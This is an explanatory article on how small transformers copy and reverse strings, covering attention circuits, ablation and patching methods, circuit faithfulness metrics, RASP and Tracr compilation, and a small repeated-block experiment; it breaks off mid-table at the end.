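# How small transformers copy and reverse strings, and whether their learned circuits can be recombined

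## The parts of a transformer and what it means to find a mechanism

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or single letters and digits) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Its rules come from training rather than a programmer. Training adjusts the numbers in its weight matrices until the predictions fit the examples, but it doesn't label what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work back from the matrices to an algorithm that a person could follow.

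Much of that work uses very small transformers and simple algorithmic tasks, such as copying a string, reversing it, or adding two numbers modulo a prime. A short program can compute the right answer for every input, so the model's outputs are easy to check. With four letters and strings of length three, there are 64 possible inputs, and a researcher can test them all. Researchers can also write down candidate algorithms before examining the model. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) gives this last point as its reason for studying modular addition, where people already understand what a good solution should look like.

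Researchers experiment on such models to learn how the components divide the work, for instance which part moves the letters of a string and which part changes them. They also test whether the components still work when taken out and recombined, in the same model or in another.

A model's outputs are not enough to answer either question. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) that all compute with 100% accuracy whether a binary sequence has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. By their criterion, the smallest group of hidden units carrying the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work on modular addition in which changing the training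 settings was enough to produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

### One string through a one-layer decoder

One example is a model that writes strings backwards. Its tokens are the letters A to D, a separator written |, and an end mark. Given A B C |, it should continue with C, B, A and the end mark. The model is a decoder, meaning it writes one token at a time and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The position of interest is the separator, position 4, where the correct next token is C.

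The model first looks up a vector for each token and a vector for each position, and adds the two. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. That output stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

At the start, the stream at position 4 holds "separator" and "fourth place" and nothing about C. Only attention can bring C over, because only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of one or more heads, and in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each head computes

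$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, written as a row vector, and the four $W$'s are learned matrices. The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of the position that reads, $x_j W_K$ is the key of a position it might read, and their dot product scores the match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in each of those two vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one. If the scaled scores at the separator, position 4, are 0, 0, 4 and 0, the weights are about 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.02, and nearly everything the head writes there comes from position 3.

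The MLP, or feed-forward block, comes next and computes $g(x_i W_{\mathrm{in}})W_{\mathrm{out}}$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It applies the same weights to each position separately, so it can turn a 3 into a 4 but cannot copy a 3 from another position.

Last, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at position 4 into one score per token, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model outputs C, appends it to the input and repeats the process. At the new last position, the head has to read position 2.

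Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions from the embedding, each head and the MLP. Layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each block, complicates this sum, and much of the theory leaves it out. The sum gives "which part does what" a fairly definite meaning, but the parts are not independent, because the MLP's input includes the heads' output.

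### What a head reads and what it writes

In the formula for a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the attention weights only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the output only through $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Elhage and colleagues build their analysis on this split between the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads, and the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it reads a position.

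In the reversing model, the QK circuit has to pair position 4 with position 3 whatever letter is there, and the OV circuit has to turn "there is a C here" into a higher logit for C. Replacing that OV circuit with one that turns each letter into the next letter of the alphabet would make the model start with D instead, without changing the attention weights. An MLP after the head could make the same change. Determining which component does which job therefore requires experiments on the trained weights, not just a description of the task.

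The split also suggests a way to study a head. Run the model once and record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In a model without MLPs the logits are now a linear function of the tokens, and one can multiply the OV matrices out into a table that lists, for each token the head reads, its effect on every possible output. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the table has some 2.5 billion entries. For the six tokens of the reversing model it has 36. (The QK circuit has a similar table, but for reversal the position vectors matter in it more than the letters do.)

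Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for copying. An OV table that raises the logits of the tokens it reads tends to have positive eigenvalues, and by that measure 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer language model copied. They don't treat this as proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it reads. Their models had at most two layers and mostly no MLPs, and they report much less success with MLPs. In the two-layer models, a second-layer head can read what a first-layer head wrote, so its attention pattern may depend on the earlier head's output, which complicates any attempt to move parts around.

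### Circuits, ablation and patching

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls the term "circuit" "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". Experiments can use a narrower definition, in which a circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is enough to produce the network's behaviour on one task. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) represents a circuit as a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per component. A component can be a whole head or a single neuron, depending on how finely one divides the network.

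To test a mask, one runs the model with every component outside the circuit ablated, that is, with its output replaced by something that should carry no information about the input. The choice of replacement matters more than one might expect. Give the reversing model one head and one MLP. Suppose that the separator's own embedding gives the end mark a logit of 3 and each letter a logit of 0. The head adds 2 to the letter it reads. The MLP adds 4 to all four letters on every input, which amounts to "a letter comes next". On the input A B C | this happens:

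| Intervention | A | B | C | D | End mark | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Head set to zero | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | four-way tie |
| Head set to its average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | four-way tie |
| MLP set to zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | end mark |
| MLP set to its average | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Head output taken from A B D \| | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | D |

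Removing the head breaks the model under both zero ablation and mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. The MLP appears necessary under zero ablation but unnecessary under mean ablation, because its output is constant and so equals its average. Both results are correct, since zero ablation tests whether the model can find the right token from scratch, while mean ablation tests whether it can pick the right letter given that the next token is a letter. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may depend on the average as a fixed offset, and zeroing gave noisy results.

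Activation patching, the last row of the table, takes the replacement from another run. For example, the head's output from a run on A B D | replaces its output in the run on A B C |. Patching can go in either direction, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Inserting activations from an altered input into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting activations from the normal input into an altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If the output needs both of two heads, damaging only one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough, damaging only one has no effect, but restoring only one brings the behaviour back.

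Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three criteria, which Wang and colleagues set out. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything else is ablated. Mondorf and colleagues write it as

$$F = P\big(M(\cdot),\; M(\cdot \mid \mathrm{do}(z = m \odot z_x + (1-m) \odot \tilde z))\big),$$

where $m$ is the mask, $z_x$ the normal activations, $\tilde z$ the replacements, and $P$ a measure that compares two outputs. Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing irrelevant, and in practice Mondorf and colleagues favour masks with few ones. Completeness means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, spare parts included.

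Completeness is the easiest criterion to overlook. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. An explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But deleting that circuit would leave nothing in the explanation, while the full model would still work because it has the other copy. Wang and colleagues test for completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still perform alike.

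The circuit they found did not fully pass their own tests. It consists of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, and it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It kept 87% of the model's margin between the right name and the wrong one. When they removed all the heads that mainly copy the name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. When they searched for damaging removals, they found cases where the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original margin.

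The criteria can also conflict in another way. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 79 heads that keeps about 60% of the intact model's margin, and a set of 189 heads that does better than the intact model. The larger set performs the task, but it does not reproduce the model's behavior because it outperforms the model.

The scores depend on how one ablates. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit. They varied the replacement values, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. They found the same dependence in a tiny model whose correct algorithm was known, because it had been built by Tracr, a compiler from programs to transformer weights. One connection carried only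 information about position, which the model used. Position does not change from input to input, so patching left that information intact and the connection did not count as part of the circuit, whereas zeroing destroyed the information and the connection did count. The choice of ablation therefore makes a large difference for reversal, which depends on position throughout.

### Three grades of evidence

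An attention plot that looks right is the weakest evidence for a mechanism and needs support from other evidence. The plot may show position 4 reading position 3, but it leaves out the OV circuit, and the head may write nothing that later layers use. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, a task that the textbook method solves with a stack of open brackets. Models with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the stack-like attention pattern that matches this method. Wen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, a model can predict optimally while its second layer attends to all positions equally, so an untidy attention plot does not imply a bad solution.

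An ablation that breaks the model is better evidence, since it shows that the component matters, but it shows little about how. Zeroing the head and zeroing the MLP both break the reversing model, though the two have unrelated functions. The damage may also come from the replacement values themselves. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports the argument that replacing activations with either zeros or averages pushes a network too far from any state it could really be in. An ablation that does no harm doesn't prove that the component is unused, because a backup may have taken over.

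The strongest of the three is an intervention that changes the output as predicted. If we patch in the head's output from A B D |, the model should write D. This is a much narrower prediction than that the model will stop writing C, since few of the many kinds of damage that prevent the right answer would produce that particular wrong one.

Replacing a part with the algorithm it supposedly carries out is a test of similar strength. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that a one-layer transformer does modular addition by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. They then replaced components with the corresponding pieces of that algorithm, and performance held steady or improved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence together. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation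 should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples that weren't used to find the circuit.

All of these tests leave the component in its original place, so they provide limited evidence about recombination. When a researcher mean-ablates everything outside a circuit, the average outputs of the other components stay in the residual stream. In the table, the MLP's average keeps the end mark from getting the highest score, so the head alone is a faithful circuit for the task under mean ablation. If the head is taken out without that average, it still adds 2 to the right letter, but the end mark has 3.

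## Algorithms for copying and reversing that attention can carry out

Copying and reversing a string only move tokens between positions without changing them, and attention can do this by itself. A head can choose which position to read in two main ways, by the position's number or by the letter there. The two methods produce different attention patterns and fail on different inputs, so it helps to work them out before examining a trained model.

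### Reading by position

In this example, a decoder's sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, followed by eight input letters x0 to x7 and eight output letters y0 to y7. BOS is at position 0, the input fills positions 1 to 8 and the output fills positions 9 to 16. At each position the decoder predicts the next token, so it produces y0 at position 8, which holds x7, and y7 at position 15.

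To copy the string, the model has to attend from position 8 to position 1, which holds x0, then from position 9 to position 2, and so on. To reverse it, the model attends from position 8 to that same position, which holds x7, and then from each later position to one position further left.

| Query position q | 8 | 9 | 10 | ... | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reads q − 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 8 |
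| Reversing reads 16 − q | 8 | 7 | 6 | ... | 1 |

Copying keeps the difference between the two positions constant, and reversing keeps their sum constant.

One head is enough for either task. Suppose the residual stream at position $p$ contains a one-hot vector $e_p$, a row of 17 entries that are all zero except for a one in place $p$. Then set

$$W_{QK}^{\text{copy}} = c\sqrt{d_h}\sum_{q=8}^{15} e_q^\top e_{q-7}, \qquad W_{QK}^{\text{reverse}} = c\sqrt{d_h}\sum_{q=8}^{15} e_q^\top e_{16-q}.$$

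After the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the right position has a score of $c$ and every other position has a score of 0. Laid out as a grid, the copying matrix has its non-zero entries on a line parallel to the main diagonal, while those of the reversing matrix lie on a line that crosses it. (Both matrices have rank eight, so this exact version needs query and key vectors with at least eight entries.)

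At position 15 the head can see sixteen positions, one with score $c$ and fifteen with score 0. The weight on the right one is therefore

$$a = \frac{e^c}{e^c + 15},$$

which is about 0.33 at $c=2$, 0.78 at $c=4$ and 0.995 at $c=8$. Earlier query positions have fewer competitors and do slightly better.

Copying and reversing use the same OV circuit, which raises the logit of the letter it reads. The output is correct once $c$ exceeds $\ln 15$, about 2.7, because the right position then receives more attention than the other fifteen combined, even if they all hold the same wrong letter. A model can therefore have perfect accuracy even when its attention plot is fairly blurred.

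Since only the QK matrix differs, swapping one matrix for the other turns a copying model into a reversing model. That works here because both matrices take the same one-hot vectors as input. Two separately trained models may encode position differently, in which case a QK matrix moved from one to the other would produce arbitrary scores.

### When the length varies

With $n$ input letters in the same layout, copying reads position $q-(n-1)$ and reversing reads position $2n-q$. Both constants depend on $n$, so the target changes with the input length. At position 9, a model copying eight letters has to read position 2, but a model copying six has to read position 4. For reversal, the targets are 7 and 3. No fixed table mapping query positions to targets can cover both lengths, so the model needs a way to find where the input ends.

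A separator after the input marks where the input ends and changes the rules to $q-n$ for copying and $2n+1-q$ for reversing. For the string A B C |, the reversing rule makes position 4 attend to position 3, as in the reversing model described earlier. Because the separator sits at only one position, later positions have to get its location through attention before they can use it to choose a letter. This suggests using one layer to find the end of the input and another to fetch the letter.

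Longer strings also lower the softmax weight on the correct position. With $c=8$, it falls from 0.995 to about 0.75 when there are 999 competing positions, so $c$ has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep it constant. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in its theory by allowing infinite weights.

How a model represents position matters too. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares absolute codes, which add a vector for each position to the token's vector, with several codes based on distance. The one from the T5 language model adds a learned number $f(i-j)$ to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Rotary codes rotate the queries and keys so that position affects their dot product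 only through the distance between them.

Distance codes suit copying better than reversal, because the distance from query to target stays fixed only in copying. A function $f$ with a peak at distance 7 copies any eight-letter string. No such function works for reversal, since a head that scores by distance alone gives a distance the same score at every query position, while the distance to the target is $2q-16$, which runs through 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14. For a string of $n$ letters, the copying distance is $n-1$ and the reversing distance is $2j$, where $j$ is the number of letters already written.

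However, they don't rule out reversal. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of a decoder can recover absolute positions even with no position code, because the causal mask hides later positions. For example, a head that attends equally to every visible position and picks up a signal from BOS receives $1/(q+1)$ at position $q$, and an MLP can turn that fraction into $q$.

Experiments give only indirect evidence on whether distance codes help copying more than reversal. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained decoders of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying and reversing lists of words. For the tasks they generated themselves, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models handled the lengths they had seen in training. On longer inputs, the models with no position code and those with T5's code ranked best,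 and those with absolute and rotary codes did poorly. These rankings are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show how copying and reversal differ. Rotary codes are mathematically relative but behaved more like absolute ones, so a code's algebra doesn't reliably predict how a trained model will use it.

Zhou and colleagues raise a more general problem with arithmetic on positions. They say that position vectors that support subtraction among 20 positions may not support it among 50, and they see no natural representation that would work for both. If they are right, a model can learn $q-(n-1)$ or $2n-q$ perfectly for its training lengths and still fail on longer strings.

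### Reading by content

The second method matches letters instead of doing arithmetic. Its best-known form is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. If B followed A earlier and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B.

In small attention-only models, two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The first, a previous-token head, copies the preceding token into the residual stream at each position. The second, the induction head, attends to positions whose stored predecessor equals the current token, and outputs the token found there. Olsson and colleagues note that one-layer models don't have induction heads, because the second head depends on the first head's output.

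Reversal can use the same stored predecessors. The second head attends to an earlier position that holds the current token, and outputs the predecessor stored there. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) calls this an anti-induction circuit.

| Task | QK compares the current token with | OV outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | the stored predecessor | the token itself |
| Reversing | the token itself | the stored predecessor |

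The previous-token head is the same in both rows, but both circuits of the second head differ. In the position-based design, only the QK circuit differs. So whether a copying circuit and a reversing circuit share a part depends on which algorithm they use.

Given the input BOS D A C B |, the copying model begins at the separator (|). Ordinary induction fails there because no visible position has the separator as its predecessor. One extra entry in the QK matrix, pairing the separator with a stored BOS, makes the head read D at position 1. When D is the current token, the head attends to the position whose predecessor is D and outputs A. This continues until the current token is B, when the head attends to the next position and outputs the separator. The separator can then serve as an end mark.

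The reversing model needs no special entry at the start because the separator matches itself and its stored predecessor is B. The next step has a complication that induction does not, because the current token, B, matches both the B in the input and the B just written. The stored predecessor is C for the first match and the separator for the second, so the head would split its attention between them. Lowering the scores for all positions after the separator would fix this. The process ends when the current token is D, whose stored predecessor is BOS.

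Neither procedure uses $n$, so the same weights work on strings of four or forty letters, as long as the scores are large enough and no letter occurs twice.

The behavior of trained models is consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues trained decoders from scratch to copy strings of distinct tokens, and models trained on lengths up to 40 copied strings of length 50 perfectly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that induction makes the task easy, but they don't claim that the trained weights follow the program they wrote for it.

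Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, to copy strings of distinct tokens forwards or backwards. They identified induction and anti-induction heads by their attention weights. Ablating the induction heads reduced forward-copying accuracy to zero and left backward copying intact. Ablating the anti-induction heads reduced backward-copying accuracy to zero and left forward copying intact. This is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different heads in that model, but weaker evidence about how a two-layer model trained from scratch would divide the tasks between its heads.

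They also found that pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models copied forwards more accurately than backwards. Fine-tuning largely removed this asymmetry in GPT-2, so they attribute it to pretraining, which seems to favour induction heads.

### Strings with repeated letters

Matching on a single letter breaks down when that letter occurs twice. On the input A B A C |, assume that the model has written everything correctly so far and that matches after the separator don't count. The second head then has these options:

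| Step | Copying: current token | Head finds | Correct | Reversing: current token | Head finds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | separator | A | A | separator | C | C |
| 2 | A | B or C | B | C | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A | B or end | B |
| 4 | A | B or C | C | B | A | A |
| 5 | C | end | end | A | B or end | end |

When copying, the current token is A at both step 2 and step 4, but the correct outputs differ, so no score computed from only the current token and the stored predecessors can be right at both steps. Reversal has the same problem at steps 3 and 5. Step 4 of copying gets harder if the head can also match letters already in the output, because the B written at step 2 also follows an A. B then has two matches, and the correct letter, C, has one.

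Matching a longer context helps. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes a copying construction that stores the preceding $n$ tokens at each position (here $n$ is the context length, not the string length) and retrieves the token that follows the matching group. In A B A C, two tokens of context are enough to distinguish the two As, because the first follows BOS and the second follows B. The method requires that no group of $n$ tokens occurs twice. Random strings meet this condition with high probability up to a length exponential in $n$, but A A A A A A fails it whenever $n < 6$. A two-letter alphabet has only four possible pairs, so every string of six or more letters repeats one.

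Results on copying are similar. When Zhou and colleagues restricted strings to two possible tokens, their models failed to generalize to longer strings. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on strings of length up to 100. At lengths 101 to 200, it copied strings of distinct tokens perfectly, both forwards and backwards, but lost accuracy in both directions when tokens could repeat. They also asked pretrained models to copy randomized Lorem Ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Among outputs of roughly the right length, errors began almost exclusively at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the text.

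Repeated letters don't affect a head that attends by position, since $q-7$ is the same position whatever letter it holds. Two tests can therefore help distinguish content-based circuits from position-based ones. Repeating letters at a familiar length should hurt a content-based circuit, and longer strings of distinct letters should hurt a position-based one. If a task uses eight-letter strings drawn from a four-letter alphabet, every string repeats a letter, so a model that solves it perfectly can't be relying on single-letter matches alone.

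### Reversal as a RASP program

Diagrams of heads are awkward when an algorithm has several steps. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input (`tokens`) and the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on (`indices`).

Elementwise operations, such as adding one to every entry, correspond to MLPs. A program can move information between positions only with `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares every key with every query and returns a true/false grid. For each query, `aggregate` averages the values at the positions marked true. `select` corresponds roughly to the QK circuit and `aggregate` to the OV circuit. The language has no loops over the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

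Weiss and colleagues model an encoder, in which every position sees the whole string and the answer appears in place of the input rather than after it. Copying then requires no attention, since `tokens` is already the answer. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) sets programs for reversing and copying beside one that swaps every a for b and every b for a. That swap is a pointwise function, and an MLP can do it alone. Reversal needs attention:

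```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input A B C, `length` is 3 at every position and `opp_index` is 2, 1, 0. The selector makes the first position read the third, the second read itself and the third read the first. The index of each position and the index it reads again add up to a constant, now $n-1$, because the output occupies the same positions as the input.

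The program has to compute `length`, because each position starts with only its own token and index. In RASP, every position attends equally to the whole string and averages a sequence that is 1 at index 0 and 0 elsewhere. The average is $1/n$ for a string of length $n$, and an elementwise operation inverts it. Reversal then takes one attention step to find the length, an MLP to compute the opposite index, and a second attention step to fetch the letter. Weiss and colleagues' compiler therefore predicts two layers with one head each.

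They then trained transformers of that size, and smaller ones, on strings of up to 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100. These are the average test accuracies for reversal:

| Architecture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 1 head per layer | 99.9% |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 23.1% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 41.2% |

The last model's embedding was also twice as wide, so that each head kept its full size. A second head in the same layer did not make up for the missing layer, which is expected if the second attention step needs the result of the first. Still, a RASP program gives only a size that should be sufficient. The sorting program also compiles to two layers, yet one-layer models averaged 99.0% on sorting. Based on the models' attention patterns, Weiss and colleagues think they took advantage of the limited alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurred.

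Even at the predicted size, the trained reversing model did not quite follow the program. In the attention plot that Weiss and colleagues show, the second-layer head matches `flip`, but the first-layer head attends most to the last position rather than equally to all positions. This could work just as well, because the last position has index $n-1$, and subtracting from that gives the opposite index. A head can find the last position at any length by giving higher scores to higher indices. However, the attention plot is the only evidence for this explanation.

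These accuracies apply to the range of lengths used in training. For longer strings, Zhou and colleagues argue that RASP is too permissive and define a restricted version, RASP-L. Its programs can compare two indices or step from one to the next, but can't do arithmetic such as `length - indices - 1`. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task and the training data are varied enough to exclude shorter, wrong programs. They didn't test reversal, but the program above uses arithmetic that RASP-L doesn't allow.

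*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealized model of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on every function that can be defined in C-RASP, a related language. Veitsman and colleagues showed that a version of C-RASP with positional operations can express both copying and reversal when all tokens are distinct, but neither when tokens may repeat. At least by this standard, reversal is in principle no harder than copying.

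### Compiling the program into weights

Weiss and colleagues' compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but it doesn't produce the weights. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), the compiler that produced Miller and colleagues' tiny test model, does produce them. DeepMind's published code for Tracr uses reversal as its worked example, with a vocabulary of 1, 2 and 3. The compiled model turns BOS 1 2 3 into BOS 3 2 1 without any training.

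Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with one node for each operation, and works out which values each node can produce. The list may include values that no real string produces, such as the negative opposite indices that result from combining every possible length with every possible index. Tracr then translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables when the values are categories. A selector becomes a $W_{QK}$ matrix, and the matching `aggregate` becomes a $W_{OV}$ matrix.

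Next, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on. Each variable gets a block of the residual stream that no other variable uses in any layer. Tracr stores categorical variables as one-hot vectors and numerical variables as single entries. Finally, it assembles the pieces and splits $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into the four matrices of an ordinary attention head.

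To compute the length, a head attends equally to BOS and all $n$ letters while reading a signal that only BOS carries. It receives $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/4 for the string 1 2 3, and an MLP converts this to the length, 3. The head that carries out `flip` closely resembles the position-based head above. It compares one-hot indices, but its score for a match is 100 rather than 8.

In these heads, BOS also handles the case where a RASP selector selects nothing. Softmax weights always sum to one, so if every score were 0, the head would attend to all positions equally, as though the selector had selected everything. Tracr can prevent this by giving BOS a score of 50. A match scores 100, which leaves BOS with a weight of about $e^{-50}$, but if there is no match, BOS gets nearly all the attention.

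The reversal program does not carry over directly to a decoder. Lindner and colleagues point out that Weiss and colleagues' way of computing the length fails under a causal mask, because it has to attend to later tokens. The position with index $i$ can attend to only $i+1$ letters, so it computes a length of $i+1$ and an opposite index of 0. Every position then copies the first letter, and A B C becomes A A A. A decoder has to read the whole input before it writes the reversed string, as in the layout at the start of this section.

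Compiled models have known circuits, so they can be used, for example, to test methods that search for circuits. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler, adds loops, while *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from trained models. But compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues list several differences. Trained models probably reuse the same dimensions for several features, while Tracr gives each feature its own. Attention in Tracr's models is practically all-or-nothing, and the models have no layer normalization. Circuits in language models also often raise or lower the probabilities of tokens, which RASP cannot express.

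The separate blocks also make compiled parts unusually easy to combine, because each part reads its inputs from known places and writes its output where nothing else will interfere. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting Tracr to compile a single component and using it to replace a learned component in a trained model. The compiled component would have to use the trained model's encoding.

One of their experiments shows how easily an encoding can change. They compressed compiled models by training a single projection that mapped the residual stream to fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The training also penalized any departure from each layer's original output. A model that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to x went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy.

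They then compressed a model that sorts numbers by computing a target position for each one and moving it there, much as reversal does. The compressed model kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original stored the target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number, even though the program, the frozen weights and the answers were all the same.

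## Small models trained to copy repeated blocks of letters

A trained model only has to predict its training data, so it may end up with an algorithm that nobody would have written for the task. An informal experiment with three tiny transformers gives a clear example. Each sequence was a random six-letter block repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF, and the models had to predict each letter from the ones before it. No model can predict the first six letters, but those six determine the other 18.

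The three models had one layer, two layers, and one layer with a change called smeared keys. Each had four heads per layer, between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters, and no MLPs or layer normalization. Position codes were added to the queries and keys but not to the residual stream, so position could affect where a head attended but not what it wrote. Training used 10,000 batches of 256 sequences, which covers less than 1% of the 309 million possible blocks, so memorizing blocks would have helped little on new ones.

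### Smeared keys

An induction head normally needs a head in an earlier layer to store each letter's predecessor. Olsson and colleagues devised smeared keys to remove that need. Each head replaces its key at position $j$ with a mixture,

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If $s$ is 0, the key at each position describes the previous letter, while the value still describes the letter at that position, so one layer is enough for induction. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, one-layer language models with smeared keys became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models hardly did.

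### The rules each model learned

The evidence for what the three models learned comes from their attention patterns and the eigenvalues of their weight matrices. Each path from an input letter to the output logits gets a score between −1 and 1, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. A score near 1 suggests copying, and a score near −1 suggests the path lowers the logit of its input letter.

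The plain one-layer model raises the logits of roughly the last ten letters, with more weight on recent ones, but avoids writing the same letter twice in a row.

In the one-layer model with smeared keys, two heads read the letter five positions before the current one. After ABCDEF, the current letter is F and the letter five positions back is A, which is the correct next letter. The other two heads lower the logits of about three recent letters, including the current one. A block has at most six different letters, so ruling out three of them reduces the loss of an even guess from $\ln 6$, or 1.79, to $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

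Smeared keys made induction possible in this model, but its main copying rule is to look back a fixed distance, regardless of which letters appear. This rule needs only position codes, so the plain one-layer model could in principle have learned it. It is unclear why the plain model learned a blurrier rule instead.

The account of the two-layer model is less certain. Its first-layer heads suppress about three recent letters, and second-layer heads seem to extend this to the last four to six. Second-layer heads also appear to find the first occurrence of the next letter, using information that a first-layer head has shifted by one position. (The suppressing heads sometimes go by the name "anti-induction heads", but they are unrelated to the heads of that name that copy strings backwards.)

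In all three models, the direct path from the embedding to the output has a score close to −1, so it lowers the logit of the current letter. This usually helps, since the next letter differs from the current one 25 times out of 26, but it should hurt on blocks such as AABBCC, where the model must repeat a letter three times. Such blocks are valid training data, but only about one block in 17,576 has that form. On sequences of these blocks, the loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in the smeared-key model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model. This failure was predictable from the weights before anyone tested for it, which makes it better evidence than an attention plot alone.

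### Similar test losses, different behavior

The loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Guessing evenly over the alphabet gives a loss of 3.26. If the average includes the unpredictable first block, even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.7 to 0.8. The losses of the smeared-key model (1.24) and the two-layer model (1.40) are fairly similar.

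They differ on sequences that start with two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF. The training data never contained such sequences, and the task does not define a correct continuation. The rules above suggest that the smeared-key model should repeat the second block, because it looks back a fixed distance, and that the two-layer model should return to the first block, because it looks for a first occurrence. Two tests compared these predictions by measuring the loss on the last 12 letters of many such sequences:

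| Last 12 letters, after XYZRSTABCDEF | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST (first block again) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
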